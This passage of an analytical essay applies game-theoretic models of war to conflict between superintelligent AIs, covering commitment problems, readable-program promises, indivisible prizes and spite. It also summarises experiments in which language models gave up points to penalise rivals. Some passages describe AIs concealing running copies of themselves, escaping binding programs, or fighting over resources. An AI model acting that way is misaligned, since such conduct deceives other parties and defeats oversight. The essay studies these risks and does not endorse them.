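Rival states face the same problem if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose that A wins 70% of the time if A attacks first, and B wins 60% of the time if B attacks first. The prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A can get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by attacking first, so it will break any deal that gives it less. B can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in the same way. A deal that both would keep must therefore give them at least 1.1 in total, but the prize is worth only 1.

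In general, no deal holds if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when B strikes first by more than the two sides' combined costs. Here the difference is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, A would need at least 0.5 and B at least 0.4, so any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.6 would hold.

If both attack, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.35, so both would still be better off with any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65. The table shows what happens if they agree to give A 0.55.

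| | B keeps the deal | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 | A gets 0.3, B gets 0.5 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.2 | A gets 0.45, B gets 0.35 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack, and each ends up with 0.1 less than it would have had under the deal.

An advantage to striking first can rule out every peaceful deal only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. If attacking only reduces the attacker's losses from war, some deals will always hold. With even odds and a loss of 0.02 for whichever side attacks, A can safely have any share between 0.48 and 0.52. Fearon also considered weapons that make total victory and total defeat both more likely. These may make war rarer, because states that care most about survival will want to avoid the gamble.

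Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often caused wars by themselves. Europe's leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they did not think war was inevitable however they settled their disputes. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the set of workable deals and so make other problems worse. In 1914, for example, a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

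Powell saw a first-strike advantage as a shift in power. A side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the example, A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 40% if it makes an offer and B responds with an attack.

### When one side is growing stronger

To model preventive war, suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, forever. Each side values the next period's yield at 0.9 times this period's, which is a discount factor of 0.9. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war costs each side 0.5 once, and the winner takes the whole stream.

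B is stronger now, with a 60% chance of winning a war. War is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to B and 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to A. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave B a permanent share between 0.55 and 0.65 to war.

Now suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in the next period and stay there. War will then be worth 6.5 to A, so A will accept no less, which leaves B with at most 3.5. The most A can credibly offer B today is all of this period's yield plus that 3.5 from the next period on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. B can get 5.5 by attacking now, so it attacks.

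With other numbers for A's later strength, B attacks if it expects its own chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to below 0.45. Powell's general condition for such a war compares the growth in A's power with what the two sides save by not fighting:

0.9 × (what A can get by force next period) − (what A can get by force now) > 10 − (what A and B can get by force now).

When A's chance rises to 0.7, the left side is 0.9 × 6.5 − 3.5 = 2.35, and the right side, the combined cost of the war, is 10 − 9 = 1. Powell found that the same condition explains why bargaining breaks down in models of coups, civil wars and first strikes.

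Fearon's own model gives a higher threshold because the rising side makes all the demands. Once A has grown stronger, it leaves B with no more than B could get from war, so B attacks before then even if it expects its chance of winning to fall only to just below 0.55. B could lower the threshold back to 0.45 if it could bind itself to fight rather than accept A's larger demands. B could not lower it further, since A would rather fight than accept less than it expects to get from war. To avoid war over a larger shift, A would have to bind itself to accept less than that.

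In this model, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack by A. The two sides agree about their relative strength, now and in the future, and this agreement is part of the reason they fight. Transparency alone could therefore make a preventive war more likely, by showing B a shift in power that it would otherwise have missed.

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would lead to a more aggressive Russian policy in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary. In principle, Russia could have promised not to push so hard there. Fearon thought such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He did not think this fear alone caused the war, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

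A rising side can sometimes do better by growing less. If A kept its chance of winning just below 0.55, it could get a deal worth about 4.5, while growing to 0.7 would provoke a war worth 3.5 to it. Fearon saw something like this in the old European practice of compensation, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. But limiting growth this way works only if a state can reliably give up whatever makes it strong.

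### Why speed matters

A can pay B only out of what the prize yields at the time, so if A's power grows faster, A has less time to pay. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 over four periods instead of one. If A gives B the whole yield in each of those periods, B's payments are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 today. B can then get up to 3.5 from the rest of the stream, which is worth 2.30 today. The total is 5.74, more than the 5.5 that B expects from war, and A still does better than by fighting. If the same growth took three periods, B would get at most 5.26 and would attack.

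Armies and economies usually take years to grow. A superintelligence that could improve its own software, or run many more copies of itself on new computers, might overtake a rival before the two could agree on compensation. Faster growth would increase the AIs' need for binding promises while leaving less time to arrange them.

Caring about the distant future also makes the problem worse. If the discount factor is 0.99, the stream is worth 100 while the war still costs each side only 0.5. B then attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.586. Powell objected that a one-off cost becomes trivial for very patient states. He thought it more natural to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything there is to share. If it destroys a tenth, a very patient B attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points.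 The risk of such an attack between superintelligences therefore depends heavily on whether war would do lasting damage to what they wanted, or only use up some time and equipment.

The thing two sides are bargaining over can also make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was fear that he would use them to press for more. The same problem seems to apply to AIs, because they would probably be dividing up the computers and energy they would fight with. But in a later model, which Powell describes, Fearon found that the two sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in the odds of winning. In this model, war occurs only if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, makes one side much stronger at once. Computers and energy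 come in small units, so AIs might be able to trade them gradually.

Powell added a different commitment problem that doesn't involve a shift in power. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and share the yield equally, but each has to spend 0.1 per period on weapons to deter the other. Peace is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. War is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 if the winner no longer needs weapons, so both would rather fight once than keep arming forever. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Superintelligences that had to keep inspecting and guarding against each other might also prefer to fight.

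### States that race to build superintelligence

Some writers fear that governments will reach this point before the AIs do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States obtained AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental tasks well before other countries. A small lead could compound, since better AI helps build better AI. Some claim that the leading state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get what it wanted from every other state indefinitely. A rival that expected this would be in B's position and might attack before the United States gained that advantage.

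Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to be able to prevent a disastrous retaliation, including a nuclear one. But they argue that even a rival's unjustified fear could be enough to provoke a war. They note that writers on this danger disagree widely about how likely it is.

The rival's uncertainty may help keep the peace. In the running example, suppose B thinks A's chance of winning might rise to 0.7 or stay at 0.4. If B thinks these equally likely, the best deal A can credibly offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 6.5) = 5.5 to B, the same as war. B can therefore accept a deal as long as it thinks the shift less likely than not. Patell and Guest similarly argue that modest reassurance might be enough if other states doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that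 it would use one against them.

They see two difficulties for any promise of restraint. First, penalties that matter to a state today may not matter once it has become overwhelmingly powerful. An American government that broke its word might lose its reputation abroad, for instance, but it would need that reputation much less. Second, governments change. Even a sincere promise may not bind the next president, and having so much power might change the intentions of the president who made it. Fearon's model leaves out this second difficulty because it assumes that each side's aims stay fixed.

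Patell and Guest therefore also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. They think America might be able to make a credible promise even if it were certain to be the only country with the technology, but only with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave, so that the promise would depend partly on the systems themselves rather than on the government that owns them.

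### Promises written as programs

Game theorists have worked out what could happen if promises were programs that others could read. In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Tennenholtz (2004) imagined a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs the programs, and each can read the others' text before choosing an action. The game relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

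In the first-strike example, each side could submit a program that keeps the deal if the other side's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both do so, the programs match and the peace holds. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets at most 0.45 instead of 0.55. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, and B gets at most 0.35 instead of 0.45. Neither side gains by changing its program, although each would have gained by breaking an ordinary promise.

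Tennenholtz proved a more general result using each player's threat point, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Any outcome that the players can bring about by their separate choices, and that gives each of them at least its threat point, is the result of some program equilibrium. In the example, the threat points are 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, which is what each gets if both attack. Programs can therefore support any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65, all of which the first-strike advantage had ruled out.

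Economists had long known a similar result, called the folk theorem, for games that the same players repeat many times. In those games, a player cooperates today because the other could punish it tomorrow. The gunslingers cannot use this method, but two programs can, because each can respond to the other's text before either fires.

The threat that makes the peace possible also makes it fragile, because an extra space in one of the programs would start a war. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, criticise Tennenholtz's equilibria as brittle for this sort of reason. His theorem also needs every program to finish running and reach a decision, which he guaranteed by using a simple language without loops. No AI could be written in that language.

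### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each promise depend on the other player's promise rather than the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must then list a price for every advertisement the other shop might publish.

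They proved that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of such promises that can support every outcome in which each player gets at least its threat point. The promises are voluntary, since either player can still play the original game without making one. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs also covers outcomes that require a shared lottery.

Suppose two players must each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Tennenholtz's programs let each player randomise, but only separately. The best they can do on equal terms is for each to fight 62.5% of the time, which gives them 3.125 each on average. If they could toss a coin together to decide who gives way, they would each get 5 on average.

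Kalai and colleagues show how to toss the coin without a referee. Each player submits the lottery it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, a fixed rule adds their numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to pick the winner. As long as one player chose its number at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. If they name different lotteries, each carries out its fallback action, chosen to hold the other to its threat point.

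As with conditional disclosure, the theorem shows that peaceful equilibria exist, but not that anyone will choose them. In the first-strike example, two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. Even two sides that both want peace could end up fighting. If A's program demands 0.6 of the prize and B's offers A only 0.5, the texts differ and both attack. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine this happening if the two can't talk first, but think it fairly likely if they can. Superintelligences could presumably talk, although they might still disagree about which deal to sign.

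Both theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs, though DiGiovanni and Clifton's work on conditional disclosure extended this kind of result to private information. The theorems also assume that promises are binding and that everyone can read them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their promises are mathematical constructs, and they leave open whether outsiders would have to supply them or the players could create their own.

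### Cooperating on proof

Two AIs from different developers are unlikely to submit identical programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explored programs that can look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, instead of checking whether their texts match. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example, a program that searches every proof up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

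It is not obvious what happens when this program meets a copy of itself. Each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither can ever get started. In fact they cooperate, as long as they can search for long enough proofs. The explanation relies on a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.
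2. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if there is a short enough proof of C, then C is true, because the program looks for such a proof and cooperates when it finds one.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" can also prove C itself.
4. So there is a proof of C. Each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

The usual form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works for programs with a limited search, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in Lean, a computer language that verifies every step of a proof.

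If the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can exploit this program, because it keeps the peace only with a rival that will keep it too. But in the first-strike example, it would attack a rival that was going to keep the deal if the rival's code were so complicated that no short proof of this existed. Any real AI might well be that complicated.

A program can also simulate its rival, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's does, which works even if the rival's code is hard to interpret. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares an earlier program of this kind to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If the program cooperates without simulating its rival 1% of the time, a rival that always attacks in the first-strike example gets 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.4515, less than the 0.55 that A gets from the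 deal.

Cooper and colleagues found that programs of this sort cannot support everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. If a program has a 1% chance of skipping this step, each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, so they can multiply without end. This is a serious limitation if there are many superintelligences.

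### Binding the side that will be stronger

A readable program can let A make the promise it could not make in the preventive-war example. Before A grows stronger, each side submits a program that checks whether the other side's program is the same. If it is, the program gives B 0.6 of every period's yield and never attacks. If it isn't, the program attacks immediately. B gets 6 from this deal, compared with 5.5 from war, and A gets 4, compared with 3.5. Neither side has a reason to submit a different program, because that would lead to a war that is worth less to it than the deal.

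In the second period, A's chance of winning rises to 0.7. War would now be worth 6.5 to A, while the deal is worth only 4. A would demand more if it could choose again, but its program keeps giving B 0.6. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to attack at the start.

The program's task is harder here than in the first-strike example, where it only had to control each side's actions at the moment when both might attack. Here it must keep controlling A after A has become stronger than B. By then a war is worth only 2.5 to B, so B can do little if A finds a way to replace the program. An AI that keeps improving itself would also have to pass the promise on to each new version, which raises the problem of trusting a successor, where the 2017 thread began. All this assumes that B can tell that A is running the program it has shown.

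The promise need not last for ever. If A commits to giving B the whole yield for the first four periods and is free after that, B's total can again reach 5.74, more than war is worth to B. This requires A to let B keep up to 3.5 of the remaining stream, which is all that would be left after A took what it could get by force. If A instead leaves B with only what war would be worth to B at that point, the promise has to last five periods. Patell and Guest similarly argue that other countries may need to trust America's restraint only until they catch up or the balance of power otherwise changes.

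Machines could have an advantage over states in keeping such promises. A new government can reinterpret or abandon what the last one agreed to, but a program that nobody can alter will follow the same rule in every period. That is also a danger, because the rule may turn out to be a bad one. If A and B had misjudged the odds, or if someone else attacked them both, they could not renegotiate unless their programs allowed it.

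### Building one successor together

The optimist in the 2017 thread went further than a promise and advised the stronger AI to merge with the paperclip-maker. Two AIs could jointly design a new AI, hand over everything they control to it, and stop acting separately. Trusting the other AI then becomes the same problem as trusting one's own replacement, and each AI only has to decide whether the successor would serve its aims better than a war would. Once the merger is complete, A can no longer outgrow B, because any new strength belongs to the successor.

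The AIs would have to decide what goals the successor should have. One proposal is to give it a merged utility function, a weighted sum of the two AIs' own measures of how good an outcome is. The resulting division depends on how each AI values resources as well as on the weights. If B's aims have a weight of 0.55 and A's 0.45, and each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, every unit adds more to the sum when it goes to B. The successor would then give everything to B, so A would never agree to the merger. If each instead values a share at its square root, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, the same weights give B about 0.6 and A about 0.4, a division both prefer to war. AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount would do better to write the division itself into the successor's design, or to let a lottery decide whose aims it adopts.

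A merger could also do better than dividing the prize, because the successor might find uses of the same resources that serve both sets of aims. The AIs would still have to agree on how to weight their aims, and each will want more weight on its own.

The handover itself brings back the problem of the gunslingers. If B transfers its resources first, A could seize them and call off the merger. Transferring a little at a time could limit the risk, for the same reason that small concessions of territory need not lead to war. But this takes longer, and a fast-growing AI might use the time to gain an advantage before the transfer is complete. Each side would also need to know that the other had handed over everything. If A kept a copy of itself running on computers that B didn't know about, that copy could keep growing without having promised anything.

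## Stakes that cannot be divided and agents that do not mind fighting

The deals described so far assume that the two sides can divide the prize wherever they need to and that each would rather avoid the costs of war. If the prize cannot be divided that way, the bargaining range may contain no possible settlement, and if either side does not mind fighting, there may be no bargaining range.

### Prizes that come in one piece

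If two sides have even odds of winning an indivisible prize, such as a throne, and war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the prize's value, the side left without the prize would rather fight. If the prize comes in pieces, there is always a division both sides prefer to war as long as each piece is smaller than the width of the bargaining range. With a range 0.2 wide, six equal pieces are enough, whatever the odds. If the prize is ten times as valuable and war does the same damage, the range is only 0.02 wide, and it can take 51 equal pieces to guarantee such a division. The more a prize is worth compared with the damage from war, the more finely the two sides must be able to divide it.

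Fearon described ways round the problem. Most disputes between states involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. The side that gets the prize can also pay the other side for it. If A takes the throne and pays B an amount m, A is left with 1 − m and B with m. Both prefer this to war if each is left with more than 0.4, so any payment between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the peace. European princes often bought and sold land before the age of nationalism, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

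States seldom do this, and Fearon thought the reasons were usually domestic. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Doubtless nobody considered having the two candidates alternate every few years, and the idea would have broken too many conventions to work. Hassner argued that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and that territory comes to seem indivisible as a dispute over it drags on. Goddard argued that whether an issue seems indivisible depends on how the two sides justify their claims while they bargain. An AI bargaining for a government would have a public to satisfy, though one bargaining for itself might not.

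### Letting chance decide

Powell went further and argued that an indivisible prize never eliminates the bargaining range. A war over such a prize is in effect a lottery, so the two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds as the war. Each would keep its chance of winning, and both would avoid the losses of fighting.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War at even odds | 0.4 | 0.4 |
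| Drawing lots at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| War that A wins 80% of the time | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Drawing lots at the same odds | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The draw's odds don't have to match the war's exactly. If each side has an even chance of winning the war, both prefer any draw that gives A between a 40% and a 60% chance. This is the same bargaining range as before, measured in chances of winning the stake instead of shares of it.

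If B loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.4 to it. Unless something binds B to honour the result, it will fight, and so would A if it had lost. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations of war instead of three. If each side is equally likely to win a war, a loser that nothing binds will accept the draw only if the harm it would suffer by fighting is at least half the value of the prize.

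The Center on Long-Term Risk also uses a lottery over a holy site as an example of a commitment problem, but its full list of causes has a separate entry for indivisible prizes when the agents have no way to randomise. AIs with binding, readable programs should rarely lack a way to randomise, since Kalai and colleagues showed how two such programs can toss a fair coin without a referee. Transparency without binding promises would not be enough, because it would only let A see in advance that B will fight if B loses the draw.

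Taking turns relies less on binding promises. In the earlier model, the prize yields 1 in every period, the discount factor is 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, so war at even odds is worth 4.5 to each side. If A and B hold the whole prize in alternate periods, the side that goes first gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + ... = 5.26 and the other gets 4.74, so both do better than by fighting. When A's turn ends, A is in the position of the side that goes second, which is still better than war, so A hands the prize over without a binding promise. With turns of two periods, the waiting side gets only 4.475 and prefers to fight. Alternation can also fail if holding the prize makes the holder stronger.

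### What AIs might be unable to share

AIs could usually divide computers and energy, but sole control of a single system, such as the network that runs a region's power supply, is harder to split. The AI that takes control could compensate the other with computers or energy, or the two could hand the system to a successor they had built together. Compensation fails if control of the system would let the holder take back what it gave, in which case the obstacle is again a shift in power.

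An AI might have a goal that only control of the whole prize would satisfy. Suppose A wants there to be no other AI anywhere, so that controlling 99% of the prize is worth no more to it than controlling none. If the whole prize is worth 1 to A and war is worth 0.4, A would refuse any division, and if it wants nothing else, B cannot compensate it either. But A would accept a random draw that gave it more than a 40% chance of getting everything, and a B with ordinary preferences would accept one that gave A less than a 60% chance. The same solution works for two AIs that each need 70% of the available resources to complete a project. However, if B lost the draw against an A that wants no other AI to exist, B would have to keep its promise to accept the result even while A was destroying B.

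Similar disputes could arise among humans. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay about a period when AI automates research and technology advances much faster, gives two examples. One side might vehemently oppose anyone introducing powerful AI while others try to build it. Or one side might insist that people be free to make whatever systems they like, while another cannot tolerate the creation of systems that might suffer. In both cases one side objects to something existing anywhere, so giving each side its own territory would not settle the dispute. They might still agree on a delay or a limit on the number of systems, unless one of them saw any such compromise as a defeat.

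The essay agrees with Fearon that indivisibility is rarely a major cause of war, and suggests that AI could make it rarer still by searching more thoroughly for clever deals. But it predicts that the dangers of rapid change will arrive before people have AI tools that are good enough and trusted enough to do this. It also warns that many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so a share of AI's material benefits might not satisfy them. This limits side payments, because a side that wants power itself may accept only power in exchange.

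### A taste for risk

Powell's argument about drawing lots also covers sides that like to gamble, which Fearon's model left out. Suppose each side values a share x of the prize at x squared, so that half the prize is worth 0.25 to it and the whole prize is worth 1. At even odds, a war that costs each side 0.1 is again worth 0.4 to each. Each side therefore prefers war unless it gets at least about 0.63 of the prize, so no division satisfies both. An even split would beat war only if war cost each side more than 0.25. But drawing lots at even odds, without the cost of war, is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to fighting. As before, something must bind the loser to accept the result.

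A taste for risk can also make private information more likely to cause war. In the earlier example, B's cost of war was equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and A could safely demand 0.55 or risk demanding 0.75. A risk-neutral A whose own cost is 0.2 makes the safe demand. If A instead values a share at its square, the safe demand is worth 0.30 and the risky one 0.43, so A demands 0.75 and goes to war half the time. Transparency would prevent that war by revealing B's cost, but the margin is small. Against a low-cost B, A's best peaceful share is worth 0.3025 to it, and war is worth 0.3.

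### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. It may want to harm everyone, a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. War seems less bad to a spiteful agent because its rival suffers too, and victory seems better because the rival ends up with less.

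To put this into the model, let s be the amount A would give up to make B lose one unit, and t the amount B would give up to do the same to A. A then values any outcome at its own result minus s times B's result. A settlement is worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and war is worth p − cA − s(1 − p − cB). Comparing the two, and doing the same for B, gives a new bargaining range:

p − (cA − s × cB)/(1 + s) < x < p + (cB − t × cA)/(1 + t).

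Its width is (cA + cB)(1 − st) / ((1 + s)(1 + t)). At even odds and with costs of 0.1 each, this gives:

| A's spite (s) | B's spite (t) | A's share in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.467 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 to 0.533 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

If only A is spiteful, the bargaining range narrows and shifts in A's favour, but it closes only if A cares about nothing except harming B. If both are spiteful, it closes once s times t reaches 1, where s and t are the number of units A and B would each give up to make the other lose one. This happens, for example, when both s and t are 1.

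Drawing lots does not restore a bargaining range. If s and t are both 2, a fair draw is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 to each side, and war is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.4. Powell's argument assumes that both sides want to avoid the destruction, but here each wants the other's losses enough to accept its own. Transparency would only confirm that no deal exists that both sides prefer to war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it quite unlikely that war would cost an AI nothing by its own standards. But milder spite still makes the other causes of war worse. In the example of private information, an A with costs of 0.2 switches from the safe demand to the risky one once s is above 0.25, because the risky demand lowers B's average result by 0.1. Inspection could prevent that war. But spite also reduces what both sides think they would save by not fighting, so a smaller shift in power is enough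 to provoke a preventive war.

### Refusing every settlement but one

The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. If A will accept only a share of 0.55, an ordinary B can agree, because 0.55 is below the 0.6 at which B would fight. If B is also unforgiving and insists that A get exactly 0.45, they fight, although ordinary versions of A and B would accept either division. This resembles a clash of binding demands, except that neither side chose its demand, so more careful bargaining would not have avoided the fight.

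If A and B can inspect each other, they will discover the clash sooner, but neither will want to give way. Drawing lots to decide whose settlement to adopt may not help either. Suppose A values its own settlement at 1, B's settlement at 0, and punishing B at 0.6. A fair draw is worth 0.5 to A, so A prefers to punish. It would accept the draw if punishment were worth only 0.4.

### How training could produce these preferences

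AI developers would not need to want a spiteful system in order to produce one. A game that Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) used in *neuralFOMO*, a study of envy-like behaviour in language models, shows how the incentive can arise. A model chooses one of four options, which give points to itself and a rival:

| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
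| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

Training that rewards the model's own points favours option A, while training that rewards its lead over the rival favours D, under which the model loses one point and the rival loses six. A reward equal to an AI's own score minus a rival's corresponds to s = 1 in the formula above, and two AIs that came to want what this reward measures would have no bargaining range. The effect is weaker when there are many rivals. If the reward is an AI's own score minus the average score of ten rivals, s is only 0.1 towards each of them, and two such AIs keep about 82% of the range.

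Scoring on absolute performance would remove this incentive, but spite could still benefit an agent if rivals gave way to it. If two sides settle in the middle of the range, a spite of 3 raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.575. Macé and colleagues describe spite here as a commitment device, because others believe that the agent will accept large losses in a conflict. They note that in evolutionary models, selection does not favour such preferences if others cannot observe them. Transparency could therefore make an AI's spite profitable by letting rivals observe it, which is a problem for those who expect transparency to prevent conflict. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) also cites work on evolution showing that selection need not favour preferences that directly maximise fitness, particularly when agents have limited information. In a simple bargaining model, Abreu and Sethi showed in 2003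 that a minority of unforgiving agents can persist if being more rational carries a penalty.

AIs could also learn spite from people. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans but that vengefulness is very common. In experiments, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, when it cannot deter anything. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain comes at the other's expense, and an AI inferring their aims might mistake this error for a wish to see the other side lose. Spite might also come from making harsh threats during training. If a threat always works, the AI never has to carry it out, so training never penalises the AI for making the threat too severe.

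Macé and colleagues suggest scoring AIs on absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games, and filtering spiteful examples out of human data. Researchers who run contests between AI strategies have a similar problem, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants. Macé and colleagues are not confident that their measures would work on an AI whose goals its developers no longer control. They also want AIs to punish cheats sometimes, and it is hard to tell punishment meant to deter from punishment the AI enjoys. A less spiteful AI might also get worse deals, as A does when its share falls back from 0.575 to 0.5, though they expect this effect to be small because rivals might not know how spiteful the AI is.

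### Evidence from language models

Ramamoorthy and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 in 896 conversations for each of three versions of their game. Each model made a choice, which it could change after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what its rival had supposedly chosen. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that penalised the rival heavily, even when this lowered its own score. In one conversation, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower the score of a rival that had played aggressively. Grok-3-mini mostly tried to maximise its own points.

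The researchers' labels for the models are less reliable than the models' choices. In one version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always took 4 points and left its rival 2, when it could have taken 5 and left 7. The researchers thought its ethical explanations might be masking a competitive choice. Mistral-Small usually chose the same option and explained it in terms of fairness, but the researchers labeled it cooperative. The instructions also presented the game as a scored evaluation, so some models may have assumed their task was to win.

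An experiment with the ultimatum game suggests the opposite. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, so refusing a low offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), three of the four models tested would accept less than human players did. GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs.

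Language models may also lack lasting preferences of any kind. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which most models showed no unified preference structure when they faced AI-specific trade-offs. A spiteful choice in a points game may therefore reveal little about how the same model would behave in a real negotiation. The points game and ultimatum game experiments did not compare models trained on relative scores with models trained on absolute ones, so the case for a link between competitive training and spite in AI still rests mainly on theory and the comparison with evolution.

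## Commitments that clash and the risks of partial transparency

Binding promises let A and B keep almost any deal they agree on, but either side can also bind itself to a demand. If both do this before seeing the other's demand, they may end up in a war neither wanted.

### Two confident demands

Suppose A and B each bind themselves to demand either 0.4 or 0.6 of the prize, without knowing the other's choice. If both demand 0.4, they split what is left over and get 0.5 each. If both demand 0.6, they fight a war worth 0.2 to each.

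| | B demands 0.4 | B demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.4 | Each gets 0.5 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 |
| A demands 0.6 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | Each gets 0.2 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will demand only 0.4. A expects 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) from demanding 0.6 and 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q) from demanding 0.4, so the larger demand is better if q is above two-thirds. If A and B each think there is an 80% chance that the other will demand only 0.4, each expects 0.52 from demanding 0.6 and 0.48 from demanding 0.4. Both therefore demand 0.6, and each gets 0.2.

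Each side made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. The situation doesn't determine what they should believe, because it has several equilibria: one in which A yields, another in which B yields, and a third in which each demands 0.4 two-thirds of the time and they fight one time in nine. An equilibrium requires each side to predict the other's strategy correctly, and rationality doesn't guarantee that they will.

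Fearon's list does not cover this war. Neither side has a secret about its strength or costs, neither expects the other to break a promise, and the prize is divisible. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the problem miscoordination and adds it to a longer list of reasons why rational agents might end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative:

| Cause | Do the agents predict each other's strategies? | Example |
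|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side cannot or will not reveal | Yes | A gambles on a large demand because it does not know B's costs |
| No way to make a promise binding | Yes | The gunslingers |
| An indivisible stake and no way to randomise | Yes | A throne, if the rivals cannot draw lots |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | Two hunters each chase a hare, expecting the other to do the same, when together they could catch a stag |
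| Miscoordination | No | A and B both demand 0.6 |
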